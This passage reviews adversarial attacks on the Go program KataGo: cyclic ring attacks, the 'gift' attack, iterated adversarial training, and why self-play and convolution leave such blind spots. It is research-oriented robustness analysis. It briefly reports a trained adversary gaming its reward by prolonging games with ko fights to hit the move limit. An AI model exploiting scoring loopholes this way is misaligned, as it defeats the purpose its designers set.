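$$\bar{\pi}_{k+1} = (1-\alpha_{k+1})\,\bar{\pi}_k + \alpha_{k+1}\,\beta_{k+1}$$

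where β is the new response and α is its weight. To play the average, a player picks one of the past strategies at random, according to these weights, before each game.

*Offline Fictitious Self-Play for Competitive Games* (2024) gives the conditions for a version of fictitious play that allows imperfect responses. The gap between each response and the best one must shrink to zero. The weight given to each new response must also shrink to zero, but slowly enough that the weights sum to infinity, so that new responses can always change the strategy. The first condition is harder to meet because the learner must eventually find the opponent's worst weakness, even if only strange moves expose it.

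Even then, the theorem applies only in the long run, and fictitious play can converge slowly, according to *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025). *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (2026) shows that in some games the average approaches the set of equilibria without converging to any one of them. That doesn't weaken the case for robustness, because any strategy close enough to the set is almost unexploitable.

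In AlphaZero-style training, the network learns from recent games between its latest versions, not from an average over all past opponents. The search improves on the moves the network proposes, but this improvement falls far short of finding a best response.

Training the cyclic adversary, which approximates a best response to one version of KataGo, took up to 14% of the compute used to train KataGo itself. At that rate, a hundred rounds of fictitious play would take up to 14 times KataGo's training compute, though each round could take less by starting from the previous response. Ordinary self-play doesn't search for best responses at all.

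### Does perfect information rescue the argument?

One reply is that Go players, unlike rock-paper-scissors players, have no need to randomise, because they move in turn and see the whole board. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, says that self-play provably converges to an equilibrium in zero-sum games of this kind. It associates cycling with other games, such as poker.

Self-play can correct every error only if the program keeps visiting every position and can learn about one without spoiling what it has learned about another. Under those conditions, it learns backwards from the end of the game. One move before the end, the result shows which move was right. Once the program plays those positions correctly, its results give correct labels for positions two moves from the end, and so on back to the empty board. KataGo's 57 million training games covered almost none of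 Go's 10^170 positions, so for the rest it depends on how well its network generalises.

A program that stops improving in training hasn't necessarily reached an equilibrium. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* proves that if a sequence of best responses stops changing, the final strategies form an equilibrium. But KataGo may stop improving only because its search finds nothing better in the positions that self-play reaches.

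Even an exact best response only has to be correct in positions that arise against the current opponent. In the thesis's example of a sequence that never settles, none of the second player's responses is correct in every position, and this is necessary for the failure. Zhou and Riis's distinction between champions and experts concerns the same gap between being correct in the positions that arise and being correct in all of them.

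### Exploits that neither copy knows

Self-play does expose many errors. Wang and colleagues expected any easily discovered exploit to have already come up in self-play, and their games against early versions of KataGo were consistent with that expectation. Playing without search, those versions misjudged liberties in many kinds of position, and the adversary beat them with no consistent plan.

Capturing a ring is much harder to discover by self-play. White has to play dozens of moves that give up territory and help only if the capture succeeds. Both colours share a value network that rates the ring as safe, so White has no reason to start surrounding it. The cyclic adversary had its own value network, which could learn from game results that such attacks win.

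Self-play may even remove habits that protect a program. Partway through its training, the adversary was winning by capturing large groups that had few liberties left. As this method became more successful against later versions of KataGo without search, it became less successful against an early one. Based on the games, Wang and colleagues suspect that the early version also failed to detect the trap, but that it made many defensive moves when far ahead, some of which happened to save the large group. Human beginners do the same because they can't tell when a defence is necessary.

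As a program gets stronger through self-play, it is likely to stop playing these moves, because they lose points and its opponent, a copy of itself, never carries out the threat they prevent. If Wang and colleagues are right about the early version, training improved KataGo's play but also made it more vulnerable to this attack.

### Are strong players less prone to cycles?

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki et al., 2020) offers another defence of self-play, accepting that non-transitivity can mislead it but arguing that the problem fades as players improve. The paper pictures a game as a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents how much the strategies at that level beat one another in cycles. There are few ways to lose to everybody, so the bottom is narrow. The middle is wide because players have many styles, each with its own weaknesses. Towards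 the top, differences in skill outweigh differences in style, so the shape narrows again.

If Go has this shape, self-play might cycle among strategies early on, but a very strong program should beat nearly all weaker ones. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found the expected pattern in human games from the chess site Lichess. Cycles were most common around the ratings where most players are, and became rarer at higher ratings.

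KataGo loses to an adversary that novices can beat, so high skill does not protect a player against all weak opponents. It may still protect against typical ones. KataGo beats almost everyone who plays normally, and the chess study covers only strategies that people have used. But robustness depends on the opponent best able to exploit a player, so skill against typical opponents offers little protection against someone who searches for a weakness.

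### How a wrong estimate keeps itself alive

Suppose Black's ring is in danger, and White, played by the same program, considers only two moves. One starts to surround the ring. The policy network gives this move a probability of 0.002, and the value network, which evaluates the ring as safe, estimates White's chance of winning afterwards at 0.01. The other move takes territory elsewhere. Its probability is 0.998, and White's estimated chance of winning after it is 0.03.

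Under KataGo's search formula, the surrounding move gets its first visit only after about 750 visits, assuming its estimated value before then is the same 0.01. The value network again evaluates the ring as safe and returns 0.01 for the new position. When the search stops at 800 visits, it has visited the move once, so the move's policy target is 1/800, or 0.00125, which is lower than its starting probability. If training lowers the network's probability for the move to that level, the next 800-visit search won't visit it at all.

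White therefore plays elsewhere and the ring survives, so the game adds another wrong label to the training data. Attacks on rings also stay rare, so there is little evidence to correct the mistake.

The random noise in KataGo's training can give the first surrounding move a few more visits. But the positions just after it look equally bad for White, so the search still prefers the other move. White would need this kind of luck many times in the same game for the attack to succeed.

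Kong and colleagues looked for wrong labels of this kind in Connect Four and Chomp, where a solver can identify them. They took positions that the player to move should lose and counted how often that player went on to win because the opponent, another copy of the program, failed to take advantage. They did this for the plain AlphaZero version and for one that also learned from the solver's moves:

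| Game | Plain version | Version with solver's help |
|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 117 of 814 (14.4%) | 150 of 863 (17.4%) |
| Chomp, 9 × 10 | 15 of 487 (3.1%) | 149 of 1,065 (14.0%) |
| Chomp, 10 × 11 | 21 of 484 (4.3%) | 0 of 793 |

Each counted position would give the value network a target of +1 when the correct target is −1. Kong and colleagues conclude that self-play produces corrupted targets, but they caution that better supervision doesn't always reduce the count. The counts come from games played by the finished programs, so they don't measure how many wrong labels the training data contained.

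The increase on the 9 × 10 board is probably due to the timing of the mistakes. The version with the solver's help made a mistake in 26 of its 60 games, with the first coming after about 12 moves on average. By then, the losing side had already faced about six lost positions, and a single mistake by the opponent could cause all of them to be labeled as wins. This would give about 156 wrong labels (26 × 6), close to the 149 counted. The plain version made its first mistake on the opening move, before any lost positions had arisen.

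Scattered errors like these do less damage than a shared blind spot. If 14.4% of the labels for a lost position were wrong and there were no draws, the labels would average −0.71, and a network that learned this average would still predict a loss. When neither copy ever attacks a ring, nearly every label for it is wrong, and averaging over more games doesn't correct the error.

### When more search helps

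Tree search averages the network's estimates over many later positions, called leaves, at the ends of the lines it has explored. To see what this can correct, suppose each leaf's estimate contains a shared error *b* and an independent random error with standard deviation σ. The average over *N* leaves then has an error of roughly

$$b \pm \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

Increasing the search from 1,600 visits to a million makes the random part of the error 25 times smaller but leaves the systematic part, *b*, unchanged. If the ring is still on the board at every leaf and the network misjudges it every time, the extra visits only bring the search's estimate closer to a wrong value.

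To correct the error, the search has to reach positions where the error no longer applies, such as those after the black stones have been captured, and visit them often enough to outweigh the mistaken estimates elsewhere. Unlimited search would always succeed, so whether a limited search does depends on how many moves the trap takes.

KataGo gets better results when it searches more, but not necessarily because it judges rings better. With more search, the adversary predicts KataGo's replies less accurately, and KataGo might also happen to build fewer rings. Wang and colleagues therefore tested it on fixed positions where it had one last chance to avoid losing a ring.

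In six of these positions, the capture was only three moves away. KataGo found a winning move in none of them with 5,000 visits, in two with 50,000, and in five with 500,000. The sixth took between 1 million and 2.5 million. KataGo missed some of the fully trained adversary's longer traps even with a billion visits. The number of visits needed can grow very quickly with the length of the trap. If each extra move required five times as many visits, an eight-move trap would need about 3,000 times as many as a three-move one.

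KataGo's developer makes a similar point in a comment on *Beyond the board*, a post about later attacks on Go programs. One of these attacks gets KataGo to give away two stones. Both the policy and value networks miss the mistake, but it is only two or three moves deep, so search corrects it more easily than the errors about rings.

### Why rings in particular?

Self-play and search can leave many kinds of error uncorrected, so they don't explain why several programs misjudge rings in particular. David Wu's explanation, in the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, starts with how a convolutional network passes information from each point to its neighbours, one layer at a time.

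KataGo's inputs mark stones whose group has one, two or three liberties, so the network has to count higher numbers of liberties itself. Wu suggests that it does this by passing running totals along the group. If a stone receives a total of three liberties from the east and has one of its own, it passes a total of four to the west. Another total travels from west to east. In a line or a branching group, each liberty reaches a given stone by only one route, so adding the totals from all directions gives the right number.

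In a ring, a stone receives the count for the same liberty from both directions, and the totals can keep going round. In a ring of 20 stones with six liberties, a total travelling one way goes round twice in 40 layers and reaches 12, so the two directions together give 24. The network would then treat a ring in serious danger as one with plenty of time. A real network needn't follow this simplified procedure exactly, but any method that doesn't track which liberties it has already counted could fail in the same way.

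Keeping track would use more of the network's capacity and be harder to learn. Wu thinks that large rings are too rare in self-play to make this worthwhile. Small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, cause no trouble because they are common and a few layers can cover the whole shape. He also reports that KataGo misjudges large rings whether their liberties lie mostly outside or are shared with the group inside.

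The post's author doubts that this explanation is complete, because KataGo solves simpler life-and-death problems with liberties inside a group. Wu replies that those problems contain no large ring, so they support his view that the ring itself matters. His reply is convincing, but KataGo's estimated chance of winning often stays high until one move before the capture, even though its inputs give the exact number of liberties once a ring is down to three. Either the network gives too much weight to its own count, or something besides counting goes wrong.

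The part of the conjecture about convolution also looks weaker, because a Go program built on a transformer, a different kind of network, loses to cyclic attacks too. Tseng and colleagues infer by elimination that self-play is a likely remaining cause. They suggest that playing only against an equal opponent that reasons the same way discourages exploration and leaves the program with a method of judging groups that fails on rings. This is compatible with the other half of Wu's explanation, that rings are too rare in self-play for a network to learn the correct rule. Wu had said before the test that a transformer might or might not be vulnerable.

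Wang and colleagues also looked for the error inside KataGo's network. They compared pairs of nearly identical positions, one with a complete ring and the other with a broken or unfinished one. Each layer has 256 channels, grids with one number per board point. At layer 26 of about 40, two or three channels differed between the paired positions across the whole board. The same channels changed in a version of KataGo that had trained on ring positions.

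The difference was weaker in positions where the ring was safe anyway, and it disappeared when the ring was already broken in both positions. These channels therefore seem to respond to the ring and not just to any small change on the board.

The mistake may start before layer 26, because the original and retrained networks began to differ clearly by about layer 21. The channels at layer 26 may only pass it on. The evidence also comes from just a few positions, and it doesn't show that changing these channels would change KataGo's evaluation. Researchers have run such a test for ladders, by copying internal values between two boards in Leela Zero.

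Newer interpretability methods might trace the ring error more fully, but no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have applied them to it. The closest work, *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, follows a Leela chess network's calculations from the board to the chosen move, whereas earlier studies mostly identified what information a network stores. A similar study of KataGo could test Wu's conjecture directly by checking whether the network keeps a running count of liberties and whether that count becomes too high when a group closes into a ring.

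## Adding positions and opponents to the training data

KataGo misjudges threatened rings partly because self-play rarely produces them and often labels them wrongly when it does. An obvious remedy is data augmentation, which means adding transformed, constructed or deliberately chosen cases to the training data. Developers can add positions, levels or whole opponents, and these methods differ in how much developers must know about an error before they can train against it.

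### Symmetries and new starting positions

Developers can add rotated and reflected positions to the training data without knowing what errors the program makes. AlphaGo Zero's developers turned every position into eight training examples this way, transforming the policy target along with the stones and leaving the game result unchanged. This trains the network to treat all eight orientations alike, which a convolutional network doesn't do by itself. Silver and colleagues dropped the method for AlphaZero because chess and shogi lack these symmetries, and the program still learned Go.

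Rotating or reflecting a position doesn't change its label, so if self-play recorded a doomed ring of stones as safe, the network trains on the same mistake in eight orientations. Rotation and reflection also can't turn an ordinary position into one with a ring.

Developers can also change where self-play games begin. Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, introduced Go-Exploit, which starts many games from an archive of positions the program has already encountered. This gives the program more training on late positions and makes the games shorter. Ten 20-move games produce as many positions as one 200-move game, but with ten separate results instead of one.

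With the same amount of training, Go-Exploit played better than standard AlphaZero in Connect Four and 9 × 9 Go. Trudeau and Bowling measured playing strength, so the result doesn't show whether the program had fewer blind spots. An archive of the program's own positions is unlikely to help with rings if the program never considers attacking one.

Positions from outside the program's own games can fill some of these gaps. KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net* describes a network that trained for several more months on 9x9 games, starting from positions sampled from various datasets. It became much stronger at 9x9 than KataGo's main networks. The developer had to find varied positions but didn't need to know which ones the program misjudged.

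A program may learn nothing from even a well-chosen position if its search never tries the right move. KataGo's training therefore also accepts "hint positions", each with a suggested move that the search has to consider. According to KataGo's version 1.8.0 notes, the program runs more full searches and fewer shorter ones in the few moves after a hint. Someone must already suspect that the suggested move is good, but the program works out what follows through self-play.

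### How many levels are enough?

A video-game developer can write a level generator and train the agent on as many levels as the generator produces. The developer has to decide which features to vary, but doesn't need to know which one the agent will misinterpret.

Cobbe and colleagues created CoinRun to measure how many levels this takes (*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2018). They trained agents on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and tested them on new ones. With fewer than 4,000 levels, the agents did much worse on new levels than on familiar ones, and a small gap remained even at 16,000. In the Procgen games, which the same group released a year later, some agents needed about 10,000 levels to close the gap. These numbers depend on the agent; in CoinRun, a larger network narrowed the gap.

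Later work showed that an agent can close this gap and still learn the wrong rule. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin had trained on levels with the coin at the far end, and more levels like these would not have helped. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in a small share of the training levels, the agent ran past it much less often. Those levels separated the rule "get the coin" from the rule "go to the far end", but someone first had to suspect that the coin's position mattered.

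### KataGo's ring positions

When developers already know of an error, they can train on positions that show it. KataGo's developer had tried this before anyone attacked the program with rings. *Updates and a New Run*, a post on the trading firm Jane Street's technical blog, describes training KataGo for a week on a single Go problem that modern programs all failed. The run used 28 GPUs and started from a network about as strong as ELF OpenGo. Self-play worked much as before, so the developer didn't have to supply the solution.

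In December 2022, after Wang and colleagues found the cyclic attack, KataGo's developer set 0.08% of the program's self-play games to start from hand-written positions based on the attack. Go players online found other arrangements of rings that KataGo misjudged, and the developer added those too. The share of games with special starting positions grew to a few tenths of a percent, according to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*.

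Even 0.08% is a sizeable change for such a rare shape. Wu estimates that large rings that aren't already safe occur in fewer than 0.1% of ordinary games, so the new games would have increased the number of games with such rings by at least 80%. The new games also began with the attack under way, so neither side had to discover dozens of unprofitable preparatory moves. A search could reach the capture sooner, which made the results more likely to be correct.

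The earlier bound on errors under a new distribution shows what this can achieve. Let *P* be the distribution of positions in ordinary self-play, *Q* the distribution in the added games, and ε their share of the training data. The program now trains on

$$P' = (1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon Q$$

No position is more than 1/ε times as common in *Q* as in *P′*, so

$$R_Q(f) \le \frac{R_{P'}(f)}{\varepsilon}$$

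With ε = 0.0008, and ignoring differences in game length, the average loss on the added games can be at most 1,250 times the average loss overall. This limit is loose, but without the added games there might be no limit at all. It holds only for *Q*, so if a new adversary creates positions in neither *P* nor *Q*, the program's performance on *P′* again guarantees nothing about them.

*Early adversarial training*, a page of *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that the retrained networks can beat the original adversary that the change was based on. They improved slowly, over several hundred million training steps.

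Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the May 2023 network, and the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues did the same with two later networks. The table's last column compares the adversary's total training compute, including any earlier versions it started from, with the compute used to train the KataGo network.

| KataGo network | Time training on rings | Type of attack | KataGo's visits | Adversary's win rate | Attack compute |
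|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | None | Cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023 | 5 months | Cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | 1 year | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | 1 year | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| December 2023 | 1 year | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | Cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

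The original attack used 10% as much compute as KataGo's training, according to the later paper. Wang and colleagues gave 14% because they used a lower estimate of KataGo's training compute.

The adversary that beat the December 2023 network built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time. Tseng and colleagues suspect that training had left KataGo with fewer weaknesses, so the adversary had to specialise. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from this attack and from the gift attack. By May, the specialised adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. But another adversary, trained against the May network, won by getting that network to build larger, oblong rings.

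### The gift attack

The other attack on the December 2023 network doesn't use rings. It gets KataGo to give away two stones for nothing, in a pattern that Go players call "sending two, returning one". Here is a simplified corner, with X for KataGo and O for the adversary:

```
   Before          X plays A1      O captures at C1

2  O  O  X  X      O  O  X  X      O  O  X  X
1  .  X  .  X      X  X  .  X      .  .  O  X
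   A  B  C  D      A  B  C  D      A  B  C  D
```

Suppose the stones around the corner are connected to larger groups. KataGo could play C1 and connect its stone, but it plays A1 instead. Its two stones now share a single liberty at C1, and the adversary captures them by playing there. KataGo could then capture the stone at C1 by playing B1, except that this would restore the first board. Positional superko, a broader version of the ko rule, forbids a move that recreates any earlier board position. KataGo therefore has to play elsewhere, which gives the adversary time to strengthen its position.

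In the real games, the adversary arranges the rest of the board so that the gift revives one of the adversary's dead groups, and KataGo loses a winning position. KataGo had trained with superko rules, and its inputs mark the moves those rules forbid. The gift wouldn't have helped KataGo even if the recapture had been legal.

The adversary that found this attack started from an early version of the cyclic adversary, which could beat KataGo without search but hadn't yet learned to use rings. Tseng and colleagues chose this starting point to encourage exploration. The attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, well above the 64 visits at which they consider the network superhuman. It worked less well against larger searches.

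KataGo's developer found that older networks also misjudged these positions, although this adversary rarely reached them against those networks. A year of training on rings had not corrected the error, because the positions do not involve rings. After the developer added gift positions to the training, the same adversary lost all 200 of its test games against the May 2024 network.

Training an adversary can also produce unwanted shortcuts. During training, the gift adversary began to prolong games with ko fights until they reached the move limit. The board was then scored as it stood, even if the adversary would have lost had play continued. The researchers began counting such games as losses, which cut their share from 59% to 22%. Making the penalty worse than the worst ordinary defeat then reduced the share to zero.

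### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Hand-written positions cover only attacks that someone has already found and described. Training against a learned adversary avoids this limit because the adversary searches for errors itself, but this training takes much more compute.

Tseng and colleagues alternated attack and defence for nine rounds, starting with KataGo's June 2022 network and the original cyclic adversary. In each round, they first trained KataGo on a mix of games, with 18% against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest ordinary self-play to preserve its general skill. They then froze KataGo and trained the adversary until it won often enough or used up its compute.

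The share of adversarial games was over 200 times as large as in KataGo's first ring training. The bound above would limit the loss on those games to about 5.6 times the average. KataGo learned quickly, usually winning more than 95% of games against the latest adversary at 256 visits, but it rarely reached 100%, even though the adversary's general play was very weak. With little or no search, it kept losing to the attacks it had trained on.

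A new adversary, the last in the series, could still beat the network from the ninth round, winning 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Its training used 26% as much compute as the defended network's, counting all earlier rounds on both sides.

Every adversary in the series attacked a ring, but the group inside it varied. It was very large in the second round and small in the fourth to sixth. Later adversaries added ko fights inside the ring, and the last one came to use a small diamond of stones. A person who had learned to stop one of these attacks could almost certainly stop the rest, usually by capturing the adversary's inner group first, but KataGo had to relearn much of the defence each time.

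The series gave its last adversary an advantage that an ordinary attacker wouldn't have, since each new adversary started from one that had beaten the previous defence. The researchers therefore trained two more adversaries that never saw the intermediate networks:

| Adversary against the final network | Wins at 512 visits | Wins at 4,096 visits | Attack compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Atari" | 81% | 4% | 5% |
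| "Stall" | 91% | 5% | 9% |

The atari adversary gets KataGo to build a ring containing bamboo joints, in which two pairs of stones face each other across a one-point gap. These joints are normally strong because if the attacker takes one of the two empty points in the gap, the defender can connect at the other. Near the end, the adversary threatens to cut one of the joints, and KataGo connects it. That move fills the ring's last safe liberty, and the adversary captures the whole ring. KataGo could instead have captured one of the many adversary stones in atari, which give the attack its name. *Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, follows one such game, in which the first joint appears at move 24 and a large ring has formed by move 102.

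The stall adversary passes for its first few moves and then also builds a ring attack. It can pass because one of KataGo's settings stops KataGo from passing in reply. A second pass would end the game, and KataGo would win if it were playing White. With that setting off, the attack fails when the adversary plays Black, though the researchers expect they could have trained a different ring attack.

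Readers of *Beyond the board* wondered whether the atari attack was a different kind of failure, but KataGo's developer replied that it is still an attack on a cyclic group, or ring of stones. The adversary had started from one that didn't use rings, yet it ended up using them. Nine rounds of practice against rings had therefore not taught the network to judge all of them.

### The cost in ordinary strength

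The nine rounds left KataGo weaker in ordinary play. The final network lost 66% of its games to the June 2022 network it had started from when both used 4,096 visits. By the Elo formula, that is a drop of about 115 points.

The adversarial games may not be the only cause. To simplify the experiment, the researchers also turned off several features of KataGo's normal training, including handicap games and random changes to the komi. Still, KataGo's developer has a reason to use a much smaller share of adversarial games, since most users want the program to be as strong as possible in ordinary play.

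### Has KataGo become harder to attack?

One interpretation of these results is that each patch covers only the known cases, so the next adversary finds another case and the program never learns the general rule. Another is that progress is slow, but each patch makes attacks harder until they are no longer worth the effort.

The second reading requires a measure of how much compute an attack takes. Tseng and colleagues propose the least training compute an attacker needs to win a given share of games without using more compute per move than the victim. To win half the games, an attacker never needs more than the victim's own training compute, because a copy of the victim wins half its games against the victim. Experiments can only give an upper limit, since someone may find an attack that needs less training compute.

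The share of the victim's compute needed to beat KataGo's official networks has hardly changed. At 4,096 visits, attackers won at least half of their games with 10% of the victim's compute in 2022, 13% in December 2023 and 9% in May 2024. The extra training needed to adapt an existing adversary fell from 1,155 GPU-days for the May 2023 network to 1,098 for the December 2023 network and 293 for the May 2024 network. The researchers attribute the last drop to a faster training schedule and luck, not to a weaker victim, so it doesn't show that KataGo had become easier to attack, but it also doesn't suggest that attacks were starting to require more compute.

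The final network from the nine rounds is better evidence of progress. At 4,096 visits, the two adversaries trained separately against it almost always lost, whereas the original adversary had won 97% of its games against the undefended network. The two adversaries also stopped improving during training. That plateau may not be permanent, since the original adversary had made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against large searches. The last adversary in the series also exposed weaknesses in the defended network at 65,536 visits.

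Comparing the compute each side used favours the defender. Across the nine rounds, training KataGo to resist the attacks took 282 GPU-days, while training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. In the fourth round, the defence took 8 GPU-days and the attack 1,195. If an attacker has to train every new adversary and the developer can patch each one with so much less compute, the developer might eventually win by training against enough attacks.

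This comparison assumes that the developer sees each attack. An attacker who keeps a successful method private can go on using it, and a later patch doesn't recover the lost games. In the experiment, the defender also needed the 5,114 GPU-days of attacks to train on. Three of the nine adversaries did badly once KataGo used 16 or more visits, so the defender may not have learned much from them.

The old weaknesses mostly stayed fixed, so the patches don't quite fit the comparison made by a commenter on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, who likened them to squeezing a balloon, where pushing in one side makes another bulge. With at least 16 visits, each defended network could usually beat all the earlier adversaries, probably because its training data still included games from every previous round. But each new adversary could usually beat all the earlier networks. The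 final attack had worked on KataGo from the start, but no one had found it until then.

On balance, the patches for KataGo's public networks have removed known attacks but haven't clearly increased the computation needed to find new ones. The nine rounds made the network harder to beat when it searched deeply, but somewhat weaker in ordinary play. It still didn't learn the rule a human learns from a few examples, that a ring needs eyes or enough liberties like any other group. More training might still teach it this, but Tseng and colleagues think the adversaries would have to take far less computation to train and be more varied than theirs. They also suggest defences that change while the program is in use, so that the same attack can't keep working.

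### KataGo's networks since 2024

The May 2024 network is the latest one for which these tests measured an attack success rate. That same month, KataGo's developer began releasing a larger and stronger type of network, which Tseng and colleagues did not attack because their software needed more work to support it. The 56% win rate at 65,536 visits therefore applies to an older network and is not a measured rate for the current one.

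KataGo's release notes don't show how vulnerable the newer networks are. *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026) and the notes for the other versions released since April 2025 describe new training data, faster training methods and many bug fixes, but no change aimed at rings. These notes mainly cover the program that runs the networks, so the developer may still be training on ring positions even though the notes don't mention it.

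In October 2025, KataGo added an experimental feature, off by default, for people reviewing games. If a user plays further into a variation and the search finds a move it had missed, KataGo can store that result and use it when the user steps back to an earlier position. The search is then far more likely to find the move there too. The feature does not change the network, and it depends on someone first leading the search to the missed move.

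KataGo's network design may also change. Its notes from May 2026 describe experimental support for training transformer networks, although the program that plays the games could not yet run them. Tseng and colleagues built an experimental transformer program that lost 78% of its games to a cyclic adversary, so a new design alone would not show that the problem is gone. But their program had far less training than KataGo and never practised on ring positions, so its loss rate is a poor estimate for a fully trained KataGo transformer.

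Every official network that researchers attacked between 2022 and 2024 lost to a newly trained adversary, including those that had trained on rings for more than a year. The current networks are probably vulnerable to some attack too, though the older results can't show how often it would succeed or how much computing it would take. A tester could start by replaying the published attacks, but a network trained on those positions may pass and still misjudge the next variation. To test the current network properly, the tester would have to train a new adversary against it and then play the two against each other at the search settings people use.

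## Building knowledge of the game into the network

KataGo's developer tried to correct its errors about rings by adding examples. Developers can also change the network so that it learns the right rule more easily, or compute part of the answer for it. Both approaches change the network's inductive bias, which is whatever makes it more likely to learn one rule than another from the same data. This bias can come from the network's design, its inputs or its training targets.

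### The same knowledge as data or as design

Developers can teach a Go network the board's symmetry by training it on all eight orientations of each position, as AlphaGo Zero's developers did. The network then has to learn from these examples that the eight boards are equivalent, and it may learn this only approximately.

They can also build the knowledge into the program by evaluating all eight boards and averaging the results:

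$$\bar{v}(s) = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{g} v(g\,s)$$

Here *g* runs over the eight rotations and reflections, including the one that leaves the board unchanged. If the network gives a position +0.6 in four orientations and +0.2 in the other four, the program uses +0.4 for all of them. Rotating the board first only changes the order of the eight terms, so the symmetry is exact, even in positions unlike any in the training data. However, each evaluation takes eight times as much computation. Designers can avoid most of the extra computation by tying the network's parameters together so that every layer preserves the symmetry.

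Building a symmetry into the network helps only if the symmetry holds in the game. It doesn't hold in most chess positions, so the same design would force a chess network to give equal values to positions with different results.

### What convolution assumes

Convolution builds two assumptions into the network. The first is that a small pattern of stones means the same thing anywhere on the board, so the network uses the same weights at every point. The second is that a point depends first on its neighbours, and information from farther away arrives through later layers. With these assumptions, a three-by-three convolution needs only nine weights to turn one grid of values into another, while a layer that connected each of the 361 points to all 361 would need 130,321.

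Both suit Go well because capturing a stone works the same way all over the board and depends on the points next to it. The edge is an exception, so KataGo's input also marks which points are on the board.

Rings don't fit the second assumption. Removing one stone from a large ring breaks it but leaves every three-by-three patch away from the gap unchanged. The network can tell whether the ring is closed only by combining information from all the way around it. KataGo's developer suspects that this is why the network miscounts a ring's liberties. Ladders cause a similar difficulty because a stone on the far side of the board can decide them.

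Parity, the odd-or-even rule behind Nim, is hard for a different reason, and the difficulty isn't especially due to convolution. The network that Zhou and Riis trained was not convolutional. They also cite theoretical work showing that networks based on attention, the mechanism in today's language models, fail at parity once the input is long enough. Another network, which could use more computation on harder inputs, reached almost perfect accuracy but failed on inputs longer than those it had trained on.

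### What KataGo's design features achieved

To measure how much each component of KataGo contributed, Wu repeated about the first two days of its training several times, leaving out one component each time. He then rated the resulting networks by playing them against each other. The network trained with every component was rated 1,329.

| Component removed | Rating after equal training | Training time needed for that rating, relative to the full version |
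|---|---|---|
| Global pooling | 1,153 | 1.60 times |
| Ownership and score targets | 1,139 | 1.65 times |
| Go-specific inputs and passing rules | 1,168 | 1.55 times |

By the Elo formula, the full version would score between 72% and 75% against each of the others. These are large gains in playing strength, but the test didn't measure whether any component reduced a particular kind of error.

The Go-specific inputs include the solutions to ladders. Ordinary code works out which stones a player could capture in a ladder now, or could have captured one or two turns ago, and which moves would start a successful chase. The network therefore doesn't have to trace the zigzag across the board. Wang and colleagues credit KataGo's modifications with protecting it from some known weaknesses, which is plausible for ladders because the network receives the solutions. But Wu's test doesn't show how much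 the ladder inputs contributed, even to playing strength, because it removed them together with the liberty counts, the pass-alive areas and two rules about passing.

Global pooling lets the network quickly use information from the whole board. At two or three places in the network, KataGo computes the average and the maximum of some of its internal grids and passes the results to every point. Suppose one grid has a 1 for each stone in atari and a 0 everywhere else. If seven stones are in atari, the average is 7/361, and every point receives this number in a single step.

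Wu argues that global pooling should help because the ko rule connects fights in distant parts of the board, and because strong players prefer simple moves when they are ahead and complicated ones when they are behind. But an average over the whole board doesn't show which liberties belong to which group, so global pooling is poorly suited to counting the liberties of one ring. KataGo lost its rings even though it uses global pooling.

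The ownership and score targets instead change what the network has to predict. Because the ownership target shows which part of the board the network misjudged, Wu expected the network to need fewer games to learn the right lesson. The benefit lasted until the end of his test runs, when the networks were about as strong as human professionals. Wang and colleagues add that KataGo uses its ownership predictions only to speed up training, not to choose moves.

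These targets can't correct a mistake that both sides of self-play share. If neither side ever attacks a doomed ring of 20 black stones, the ownership target marks all 20 points as Black's, so the network receives 20 wrong labels as well as a wrong result. When someone does capture the ring, the same target shows exactly which points the network had misjudged, which may make added ring positions more useful.

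Of these measures, only the rule against passing too early has had a clear before-and-after test on a specific error. After Wang and colleagues added it, the pass adversary lost every test game. KataGo's original passing rules slightly favoured a pass whenever playing on would lead to the same score, so that training games would finish sooner. The new rule forbids the losing move without teaching the network anything about scoring, and it caused the mistakes in seki described earlier.

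### A Go program without convolution

The programs first known to lose to the cyclic attack all used convolution, or probably did. To find out whether convolution was responsible, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer instead. Attention in a transformer can directly combine information from any two parts of the board in a single layer, however far apart they are.

Their largest network had 16 layers and trained for 563 GPU-days, entirely on games it played against itself. It learned more slowly than a convolutional network and was weaker with the same amount of search. But with 32,768 visits a move, it reached an estimated rating of 3,877, comparable to the strongest professionals, according to *Vision transformer*, a page on the project's website. It also won two of three games against professionals.

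The transformer lost a game to Ryan Li, a 4-dan professional, who gained an early advantage with the flying dagger, a corner sequence. KataGo had learned to handle this sequence from positions added to its training. The transformer wasn't trained on those positions and had the same weakness KataGo once had. Li agreed to avoid the sequence in a rematch, which the transformer won.

The transformer also lost to the cyclic attack. The original adversary, which had never trained against it, won 2.5% of games when the transformer used 512 visits. After further training against the transformer, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits. In one of these games, the transformer captured the group inside its ring at move 255, which should have removed the danger. But the adversary moved back into the empty space, built a new group there and captured the ring by move 335.

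Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, also beat the program by hand. He gave his surrounding groups plenty of liberties so that the program could save the ring only by recognising the danger early.

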